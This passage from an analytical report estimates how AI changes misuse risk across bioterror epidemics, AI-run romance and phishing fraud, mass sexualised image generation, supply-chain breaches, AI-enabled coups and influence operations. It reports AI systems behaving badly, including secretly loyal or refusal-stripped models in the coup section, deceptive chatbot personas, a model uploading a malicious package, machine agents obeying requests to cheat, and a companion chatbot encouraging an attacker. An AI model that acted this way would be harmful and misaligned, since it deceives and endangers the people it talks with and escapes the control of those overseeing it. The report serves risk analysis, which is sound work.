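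The scenario also changes which groups account for most of the risk. Without AI, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of it, although they make up less than one in a thousand of the model's population. With AI, they account for 21% and science graduates for 60%. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

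AI's help with planning is half of the scenario, but the calculation makes no net adjustment for it. Righetti reasons that this help would raise the share of people who get past practical obstacles, but that the extra people who succeeded in the laboratory with AI would be less able on average, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect. In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, and the median rises to 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

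The Active Site trial did not find a gain of ten percentage points, but it narrowly fails to rule one out. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial is only loosely comparable to Righetti's test, because it lasted eight weeks and Righetti's test would give the comparison group the AI models of 2023. The trial's pooled estimate for the central tasks is that AI multiplies success by 1.3. If AI did the same for everyone's laboratory success and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.20%. Using the 4.16 from the computer study would give 0.62%, but that number measures accuracy on benchmarks, so it does not belong in the part of the formula for laboratory success.

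Novices' tendency to give up also limits AI's effect on them. Righetti uses past plots, surveys and ordinary behaviour such as dieting to estimate that only 32% of people who work for a month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. In a survey, the median expert gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months of effort and a 7% chance after twelve. So any successes today would come mostly from unusually persistent people. To raise the number of successes by much, AI would have to help ordinary novices finish before they gave up.

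### How many people would try

Righetti counts people as trying if they aim to use a virus as a weapon and spend at least a month on it in a given year. There are almost no past cases, so the estimate relies on comparisons with other kinds of violence.

| Comparison | Yearly rate | How Righetti interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who try to crash their planes | 1 in 3 million pilots | An epidemic attempt is probably over ten times rarer |
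| Mass public shootings in the United States | 1 in 66 million adults | An epidemic attempt is probably over ten times rarer |
| Known pursuit of biological agents by graduates | 1 in 100 million | Roughly right |
| Plots to kill a US president | 1 in 400 million adults | Roughly right |
| Past groups that might have chosen an epidemic if they could | 1 in 450 million graduates | The true rate is probably higher |
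| Violence from beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 1 in 2.1 billion adults | Too low, because some attackers have no ideology |

The model's rate for science graduates is 3 in 100 million, or 1 in 33 million. This is higher than every rate in the table except the one for pilots. An appendix to the report combines several of these methods and arrives at 1 in 1 billion, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion, so the model's rate is above the appendix's range.

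An arithmetic error may explain part of this gap. The main text puts plots against presidents at about 32 per 400 million people per year, or 1 in 12.5 million. The appendix counts 32 plots since the Second World War in a population averaging about 175 million adults, which works out at 1 in 400 million per year. The main text overstates this rate, one of its main comparisons, by a factor of about 32.

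The public record may also understate the rate, because police may never publicise a plot they stop and plotters who give up may leave no trace. Public sources record about one case every three years of people in the United States using or seeking a certain poison, but some specialists told Righetti they believed the true number was over ten a year. Experts who estimated the rate of epidemic attempts directly also gave higher figures, although Righetti considers some of those figures unreasonably high.

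Even so, the model's rates require many attempts to have gone undetected. If the rates apply to everyone in each group, not only those with the skill to succeed, two to three people a year would spend at least a month trying to start an epidemic, or about 80 people over three decades. The database that Righetti used lists only 13 cases since 1993 of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins, and most of those individuals probably did not want to start an epidemic.

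Righetti assumes that biologists with PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt a biological attack, because they know that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of success. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters fits this pattern. Amodei, by contrast, argues that skilled people have rarely wanted to cause mass death. Of the people who reviewed Righetti's estimates, four argued that people with technical training were less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite.

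In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for science graduates and for everyone else but leaves the rate for biologists unchanged, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had made success much more likely. This is plausible, but no data support a factor of two rather than one or five. One reviewer considered raising the rates and decided it was too speculative. Without the doubling, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase.

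The next table shows how the result changes with other rates, using the rounded values from earlier.

| Assumption about who would try | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Ten times higher for everyone | 1.6% | 11% |
| Ten times lower for everyone | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1 billion for everyone except biologists, doubling with AI | 0.12% | 0.28% |

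If every rate is wrong by the same factor, AI still multiplies the risk by about seven, but the number of added deaths changes by that factor. Righetti's medians imply 12,000 more deaths a year because of AI. That estimate would be 120,000 if intent were ten times higher and 1,200 if it were ten times lower.

In the last row, which uses the appendix's rate for people without a biology PhD, AI only slightly more than doubles the risk. The earlier point that a researcher can estimate the relative increase without knowing how many people want to attack therefore holds only within a single group. When AI helps some groups more than others, the relative increase depends on how would-be attackers are divided among them. If almost nobody outside biology would try an attack, giving ten million outsiders the ability adds little risk.

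Intent and ability also reinforce each other. Righetti estimates fewer than 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, fewer than 33,000 if only their rate of trying rises to 1 in a million, and more than 100,000 if both rise.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, and Rocco Casagrande, who had taken the test tubes to the White House. Each reviewer estimated every quantity in the model and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the product of their individual estimates.

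| | Chance of an epidemic, no AI | Chance in the AI scenario | Deaths a year, no AI | Deaths in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Median of the six specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The specialists expected AI to add 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. Their median estimate of how many people would be enabled in the AI scenario was 350,000, compared with Righetti's 981,000. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought its effect could be stronger than others expected.

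The reviewers' medians differ little from Righetti's compared with the uncertainty around them. Righetti's 90% interval for the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the reviewers' runs from 0.1% to 3.3%. For some quantities, two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The uncertainty also grew at each stage, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

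The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers and may have stayed close to them. A larger survey avoided this problem by asking 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to about 2% in a similar scenario. Righetti suggests that these figures may be higher partly because they include laboratory accidents.

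### Objections to putting numbers on it

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make a risk look too small. People who succeed at a hard step are usually more capable or determined than average, so they are also more likely to succeed at the next one. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and tried to allow for it. The evidence suggested that about 20% of novices would get past the practical obstacles. Righetti raises this to 50% in the text for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory, but uses 26% in the main table. With 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 2% instead of 1.1%. Several reviewers doubted whether anyone could separately estimate the chance of getting past the practical obstacles.

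There is even less public evidence on the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. The surveyed experts split into two camps on whether a suitable virus is known, so a middle estimate represents neither well. If Montague is right that nobody can tell without testing whether an engineered organism will spread, attackers who choose a new design would have a lower chance of causing an epidemic than this estimate. One reviewer objected that the outcome depends as much on the population and its surroundings as on the attacker's technical skill.

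The estimated death toll depends heavily on whether the analyst includes the worst epidemics. Righetti compared several sources on natural epidemics and found that most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest.

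Downes and Hobbs would probably call this estimate misleading, as they did with estimates of nuclear terrorism, because there is no record of past attacks to check it against. That is a good reason not to treat 14,000 deaths as a forecast. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model has to assume something about these quantities, and writing the assumptions down lets others find mistakes, such as the two rates for plots against presidents.

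Some decisions may not need a precise estimate. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. If intent were ten times lower, the loss would still be about $10 billion a year, which could justify a targeted safeguard on the few biological tasks that matter most. That would be a much weaker reason for withholding a generally useful model from everyone.

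## How a system's reach multiplies the harm one person can do

Most harmful acts do not spread by themselves as a germ does, so someone who wants to harm many people needs another way to reach them. Causing harm on that scale need not take much skill. A simple trick that takes $20 from each of a million people steals twice as much as a brilliant theft of $10 million from one bank.

A person can harm many people by repeating an act that takes little effort, attacking a system that many others depend on, or controlling a widely used AI system. In the formula for expected harm, repetition raises the number of attempts, and attacking a shared system raises the damage per success. Controlling a widely used AI system can do both, and it might also give one person the kind of power that used to require an army and a civil service.

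### Why cheap conversation changes fraud

Sending a fraudulent email cost almost nothing long before AI, but the work of handling replies limited how many people a fraudster could cheat. Herley (2012) explained in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that once somebody replies, the fraudster has to spend hours persuading a person who may back out at the last moment and pay nothing.

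Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

d > C ÷ (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

Many scam emails tell an implausible story, which keeps away people who would reply but never pay. In one online collection, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although Nigeria is notorious for this fraud. A more believable story would bring more replies, but most of the extra ones would come from people who wasted the fraudster's time. The implausible story also keeps away some people who would have paid.

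AI lowers C. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations ends with a payment of $500, so that a conversation earns $0.50 on average.

| | A person does the talking | AI does the talking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $2.00 | $0.02 |
| Average profit per conversation | −$1.50 | $0.48 |
| Result of a million conversations | $1.5 million loss | $480,000 profit |
| Share who must pay for the fraud to break even | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 |

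A fraudster who relies on human labour has to leave most of these people alone or find a way to pick out the likely victims beforehand. AI lets the fraudster talk to all of them, and 1,000 people lose $500 each, even if the AI is no more persuasive than a person. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this change in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that the labour of persuading people limited fraud more than the number of replies did.

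Lower costs also help beginners. Herley calculates that someone who has $10,000, pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $0.20 per attempt, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts, about 50 of which would succeed. Cheaper conversations also weaken the defence provided by "scam-baiters", who pretend to be victims to waste fraudsters' time. If a conversation costs 2 cents instead of $2, scam-baiters have to draw fraudsters into 100 times as many conversations to do the same financial damage.

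### Whether AI can replace the people who do the talking

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested the first step of a fraud, getting someone to click a link. It divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who received personalised emails from human experts, 54% of those who received emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% of those who received emails from an AI system with human help. The groups were too small to establish that AI equals the experts, and someone who clicks a link may still not send money. But the AI emails clearly worked much better than the control emails. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* estimates that automating the whole process cuts its cost by more than 95%.

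Other frauds, such as romance-baiting, need weeks of conversation. Criminals build a friendship or romance by text, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, mostly by following scripts.

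The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the person. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might do better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with both partners every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. The experiment is good evidence that AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it would steal more money than a practised fraudster would.

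All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks like translating messages and drafting replies. But Gressel and colleagues heard of no gang that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The $2 in the worked example would therefore be too high for these gangs, and they have less to gain from AI than a fraudster who pays ordinary wages. The gangs' advantage from forced labour will shrink as AI gets cheaper or the police raid more compounds.

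The gangs also leave the last stage, taking the money, to their most skilled staff. Herley similarly argues that criminals can collect stolen passwords by the million but cannot turn them into cash without recruiting people to move the money. If AI brought ten times as many victims to the last stage, a gang could not rob them all without more skilled staff.

### A dating network with 4,700 AI personas

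One business avoided this bottleneck by charging for the conversation itself. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio, which it calls GTG-15001, had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The apps claimed that everyone was human. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio needed no specialist to extract the money.

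Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 169,000 a day. If one worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to keep up. The studio also hired some real people, and showed users about one for every three AI personas. These workers helped convince users that the apps were genuine by making live video calls and following users on social media, which Claude could not do.

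Nobody has published how much money the users lost. The average was at most about 94 messages per user, so many of the losses may have been small. Some of the harm was not financial, since a few users told a persona about serious illness or acute distress and the model stayed in character. The case shows that AI can sustain deception on this scale. AI use seems to be growing in other dating fraud too. Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures* reports that the company found little generative AI in romance scams for its 2025 report, but has since seen scammers increasingly use it to create detailed false personas.

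### Millions of images from one-sentence requests

When a harmful act takes little effort to repeat, the repetition can also come from many people who each do a little. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

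They conservatively estimate that at least 1.8 million of these images sexualised women. They used AI models to classify 525,000 images, and people checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children over a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group judged 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images to be sexualised. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, which partly explains the higher figure. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate sample.

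The best minimum for women is 1.8 million images, and 3 million is a reasonable estimate under the broader definition. The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone makes the plausible range about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. All these estimates count images, not victims, and some images may have shown invented or consenting people.

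Even so, the number is far larger than in earlier collections. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Other tools could already make such images, but Grok required only a sentence and published the result on a network where the victim's friends and colleagues might see it.

X could also reduce the harm with a single decision. On January 8 it restricted image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. It later barred users from asking that account for images of real people in revealing clothing, though these rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

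### One breach that exposes many organisations

Attackers can avoid targeting victims one by one if they break into a company that many others use. The hypothetical hacker in the earlier example succeeds in 4% of attempts and spends 40 hours on each. Breaking into 200 organisations separately would take about 5,000 attempts, or 100 years of full-time work. If one supplier held data for all 200 and was ten times harder to break into, the hacker would need about 250 attempts, or five years.

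Anthropic describes a data theft by a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The affiliate breached one provider of online software and took data from about 200 of its customer organisations. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens across more than 40 corporate networks. These tokens let software into an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate breach of another software provider, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations.

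These attackers got their reach from the providers' position, not from AI, and criminals were attacking shared suppliers before they had AI. Claude helped them use that position quickly. In the second breach, it worked out how the provider's systems handled logins and built tools to export many customers' data at once. Another affiliate looked for ways in by repeating a low-effort search across 1.8 million Android apps, which it downloaded and checked for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

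The number of organisations exposed is an upper limit on the number seriously harmed. Some stolen records are worthless, and some victims refuse to pay. A shared system may also spread harm to only a small share of its users. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a repository used by programmers all over the world, but only fifteen systems installed it.

Other attackers use a shared system to find a few specific targets. The Russian espionage group described earlier broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi. It redirected guests' connections to its own servers, then focused on people linked to Ukraine.

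### Whether a small group could use AI to seize power

Someone who controls an AI system can direct every copy of it at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country. A dictator can fail if enough soldiers and civil servants refuse to cooperate, and AI that did their work would remove this check.

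Suppose a coup needs 100 officials and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all cooperate is 60%. Real officials influence one another, so a few refusals might set off many more, or fear might keep everyone in line. Either way, a plotter who needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse or warn somebody.

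The argument concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research organisation that published the report, names leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. It gives three ways in which such systems would raise the risk:

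- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. A president might, for example, have military AI systems built to follow the president's orders even when these broke the law.
- An AI system could have a secret loyalty. An insider might train it to serve one person and hide this, and a government might then adopt it without knowing.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, and use them before anyone else could build a defence.

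Some recent cases show AI replacing part of a state's workforce. Anthropic found that one person, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. This person had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A team of human engineers might have objected or told a journalist. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

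These cases are much better evidence that AI can help a government watch people than that it could help someone overthrow one. Mali's intelligence service already had legal authority, buildings and armed officers. Today's AI cannot arrest a crowd or hold a parliament building, so a plotter would still need soldiers. Davidson and colleagues' argument can rest on future systems, but it still requires AI to control enough physical force or a plotter to find a way to win without much of it.

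AI would not necessarily favour the coup if the legislature, the courts and other companies had systems as capable as the general's, which is why exclusive access is so important to the argument. A lead of a few weeks might be useless to a plotter who needed a year to prepare, but decisive for one who could disable the defenders' computers in a day.

An AI workforce might also refuse harmful orders. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. If one copy of a model refuses an order, the other copies will probably refuse it too, so a well-trained model could stop a coup more reliably than 100 officials with mixed loyalties. But refusals protect people less when a user hides the purpose of a request. Two Iranian surveillance units were refused when they openly asked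 for profiles of people, but they got help with many of their software requests. A plotter who controlled the model's training could remove the refusals altogether.

The plotter would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on a forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that relying on AI to carry out a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power, because few people would be left to control it. This might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would go ahead, and an AI takeover could be worse than the coup.

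Davidson and colleagues therefore identify a plausible way for one person to gain extreme reach, but nobody yet knows how likely it is. The danger would be greatest with the malevolent leaders discussed earlier, because they already have authority and lack only enough willing helpers.

### When reach does not turn into harm

A message does no harm if nobody reads it, and AI does not give people more time to read. If 10,000 people each read ten news stories a day, their daily total is 100,000, whether propagandists publish 50 fake stories or 50,000. Extra fake stories compete for the same attention, often with other fake stories.

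Influence operations try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine that used Claude and rates the reach of eight on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, where content stays within a single community on one platform, to Category Six, the widest exposure. One operation was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

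| Operation | Output | Category | Audience found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | One | No sign of reaching real people |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two | No evidence of spread to real communities |
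| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three | Videos on several platforms, with no evidence of a wider audience |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | Four | Radio listeners, Telegram channels and local news outlets |

How much these operations published was a poor guide to how many people they reached. The French agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages and attracted little attention, while the Russian operator reached people through a radio station they already listened to. Four accounts linked to Russian state media, the one unrated case, also got material into established outlets, although one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views. Operators can use AI to write material at little cost, but it cannot easily get them an audience that trusts them or regularly listens to them.

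These results probably understate the audience such operations could reach. Anthropic often bans the people involved while they are still building a network, and it sees little of what happens after the content leaves Claude. The scale also measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone changes their mind. An operation aimed at a few people can do harm without a large audience. In one case, the operators had an AI agent imitate a real Iranian activist and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. They also compiled detailed psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, where political activity can lead to arrest.

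Large operations are also easier to detect. On September 11, 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites shared hosting, which let investigators trace all 70 to one operator. Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance per month of being recognised as fake, and recognising one exposes the rest. A network of 70 sites then has about a 51% chance of exposure each month, compared with 1% for a single site.

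Targets also adapt by becoming more suspicious with experience. In the fraud example, 1 in 1,000 people pays. If that share fell to 1 in 50,000, a conversation would earn only 1 cent on average, and a fraudster would lose money even using AI at 2 cents per conversation. Herley notes that competing fraudsters have a similar effect because they use up the same pool of victims. It is unknown how quickly people would become suspicious, and those who learn by being defrauded will already have lost money.

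Software can do some of the adapting for them. In the phishing study, the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. A filter that stopped 97% of fraudulent messages would force an attacker to send about 33 times as many to reach the same number of people. The attacker might be able to send that many, but the extra traffic would be easier to notice.

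Filters that judge each message separately do much worse against slow frauds. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them, because each message was friendly and harmless by itself. GTG-15001's instructions to Claude likewise looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The huge number of messages it needed was harder to disguise, because it got them through networks of throwaway accounts, which Anthropic can often detect without reading a suspicious conversation.

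## Whether AI makes people more willing to do harm

Most of the estimates so far treat the number of people who want to do harm as fixed and cover only what AI lets them do. Righetti's scenario is an exception because it doubles the rate of attempts in two of its three groups. AI might also change people's willingness, meaning how likely someone with a given grievance or goal is to attempt a harmful act.

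Someone who weighs up a harmful act will attempt it if

chance of success × gain > effort + guilt + (chance of being caught × penalty).

People in a rage or a crisis don't calculate like this, but the formula helps to sort out four ways in which AI could raise willingness:

- An easier act attracts more attempts, because AI reduces the effort or improves the chance of success.
- Handing the act to a machine may weaken a person's sense of responsibility, and with it their guilt.
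- A chatbot may encourage a plan, so that it seems more worthwhile or less wrong.
- A person may expect not to be caught, for instance because there is no human accomplice who could go to the police.

AI could also lower willingness. A refusal adds effort and may remind the person that the act is wrong. A crisis may pass while they look for another tool. A chatbot can argue against the plan or refer someone in distress to a doctor or a crisis line.

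Small changes in these deterrents could matter a great deal, because so few people are close to acting. Suppose 10,000 people hold a grudge, and the gain they expect from an attack is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the deterrents add up to 99 on the same scale, 100 people will attempt an attack. If AI lowers the total to 98, 200 will. If a refusal raises it to 99.5, only 50 will. Nobody has measured how expected gains are really spread, so the doubling is only an illustration.

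### How opportunity affects action

Criminologists have long argued that opportunity affects how much crime people commit. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime can happen only when a motivated offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, with nobody there able to prevent it. They used it to explain why burglary and theft rose in the United States after the Second World War while incomes and education improved. More homes stood empty during the day, and valuables such as televisions became easier to carry away. The theory takes offenders' motives as given, so it can explain a rise in crime without assuming that people became more malicious.

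Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew made a related argument in 1988 using British suicide figures. Between 1963 and 1975, suppliers gradually made domestic gas less toxic, and the number of suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 a year to 3,693, while suicide increased in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 40% of the deaths in 1963, roughly 2,300, and almost none by 1975. Since the total fell by about 2,000, deaths by other means rose by fewer than 300. Most of the people who would have died by gas apparently did not turn to another method.

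The fall in suicide is more striking because unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and rising unemployment had previously gone with more suicide in Britain, as Kreitman and Platt note in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*. But some people may have switched to other methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicide by other methods rose, markedly in some groups. The change of gas also seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that other forms of suicide happened to be rising there at the same time. They may be right, but people switching methods would produce the same pattern.

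The analogy with AI works best for harms that people can do in a moment with a tool they already have. The many sexualised images that X users made with Grok are an example. Many of those users probably would not have bothered to make them with other software, although they were also copying one another.

The comparison with British gas suicides works less well for planned attacks. A suicidal crisis may pass within hours, whereas someone who prepares an attack for months has time to find another method. Changing the gas supply also removed a means of suicide from almost every home at once, but someone refused by one AI model can try another, as an attacker in the Talos logs did by switching to an uncensored model. The British figures still give good reason to expect that ease affects how many people act, but they can't be used to estimate the size of that effect for AI-assisted violence.

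### Cheating through a machine

The best experimental evidence on delegation concerns petty dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 people did a task with ten private die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, using one of three interfaces.

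| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad people feel about cheating. They feel worse when they have to spell out the lie, for example by writing a rule to report a six after rolling a one, than when they can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine. Honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation may weaken restraint a little even when the instructions are not vague.

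Part of the difference may come from the options people were given. The dial had seven positions, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone choosing at random would be honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed rate. The main results also held when the researchers compared the average rolls reported, but random choices would raise that average too. On the other hand, changing the dial's labels made little difference, and a separate group of people mostly understood what each set of training data would make the machine do.

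In a second study, 801 people chose whether to report for themselves or delegate. Those who delegated behaved much like the participants in the first study, taking advantage of a vague interface when they had one. About half delegated whichever interface they had, contrary to the prediction that vaguer interfaces would attract more people.

Typing instructions in ordinary language, as people do with a chatbot, had a smaller effect than using the dial. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a version about tax, where 35% of declared earnings went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. How people give instructions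 therefore seems to matter more than whether they give them to a machine.

Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Machine agents will therefore produce more cheating than human agents would, even if people are no more willing to ask for it.

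The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced them, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. Adding warnings reduced compliance. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's instructions, worked best, but a developer can write such a specific ban only for misconduct it has foreseen.

### What a few cents can show about serious harm

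Behaviour in the die-roll task predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite links to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, and *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) adds absence from work without a reason. These are all minor offences, and the task's results are most reliable for behaviour of that kind.

The percentages do not apply to violence. A participant who cheated fully gained about 25 cents, harmed no identifiable person and ran no risk of arrest. Most people who would cheat for 25 cents would never injure a stranger for any amount of money. The experiments also measure the average behavior of ordinary people, while serious violence comes from a very small number of unusual people, whose restraint may respond differently to AI or may already be gone.

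The mechanism could still operate wherever someone can ask for a result without mentioning the harm. A manager who tells an agent to increase revenue may get fraud or price-fixing without having asked for either. Vagueness seems less likely to ease the conscience of someone planning a bombing, who has to know what the help is for. The Russian team that designed drones to pick their own targets falls between these cases, because its members knew that people would die but not which ones.

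Researchers have also tested whether encouragement from AI makes people more likely to lie. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), 395 people wrote advice, and 1,572 others read advice from either a person or an early language model before a die-rolling task in which they could lie for money. Advice in favour of lying made people lie more, and the model's advice had about as much effect as human advice. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* reports the same result and finds that advice to be honest had no effect.

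That finding is discouraging if we hope chatbots will talk people out of harmful plans. But reading one short text about a die roll is very different from being lonely and talking to a companion chatbot for weeks. The court record of one attempted killing suggests that a chatbot's words can either encourage or discourage harm.

### Windsor Castle, 2021

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, a chatbot app, and exchanged long messages with it.

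*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records that Chail told a psychiatrist he conceived the plan to kill the Queen in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for police and military jobs that spring, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2. The judge found that the idea came before his mental illness, and by these dates it also came well before he joined Replika. Gizmodo reported that prosecutors claimed Chail had not decided to act until he told Sarai about his thoughts. That is hard to reconcile with his buying the weapon 23 days before he joined the app.

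Sarai did encourage him. When Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so, and it reassured him when he asked about acting earlier than planned. He expected to die and be united with Sarai in death, and told a psychiatrist that this was a considerable part of his motivation. The psychiatrist treating him thought he had been especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who disagreed about much of the diagnosis, also thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions.

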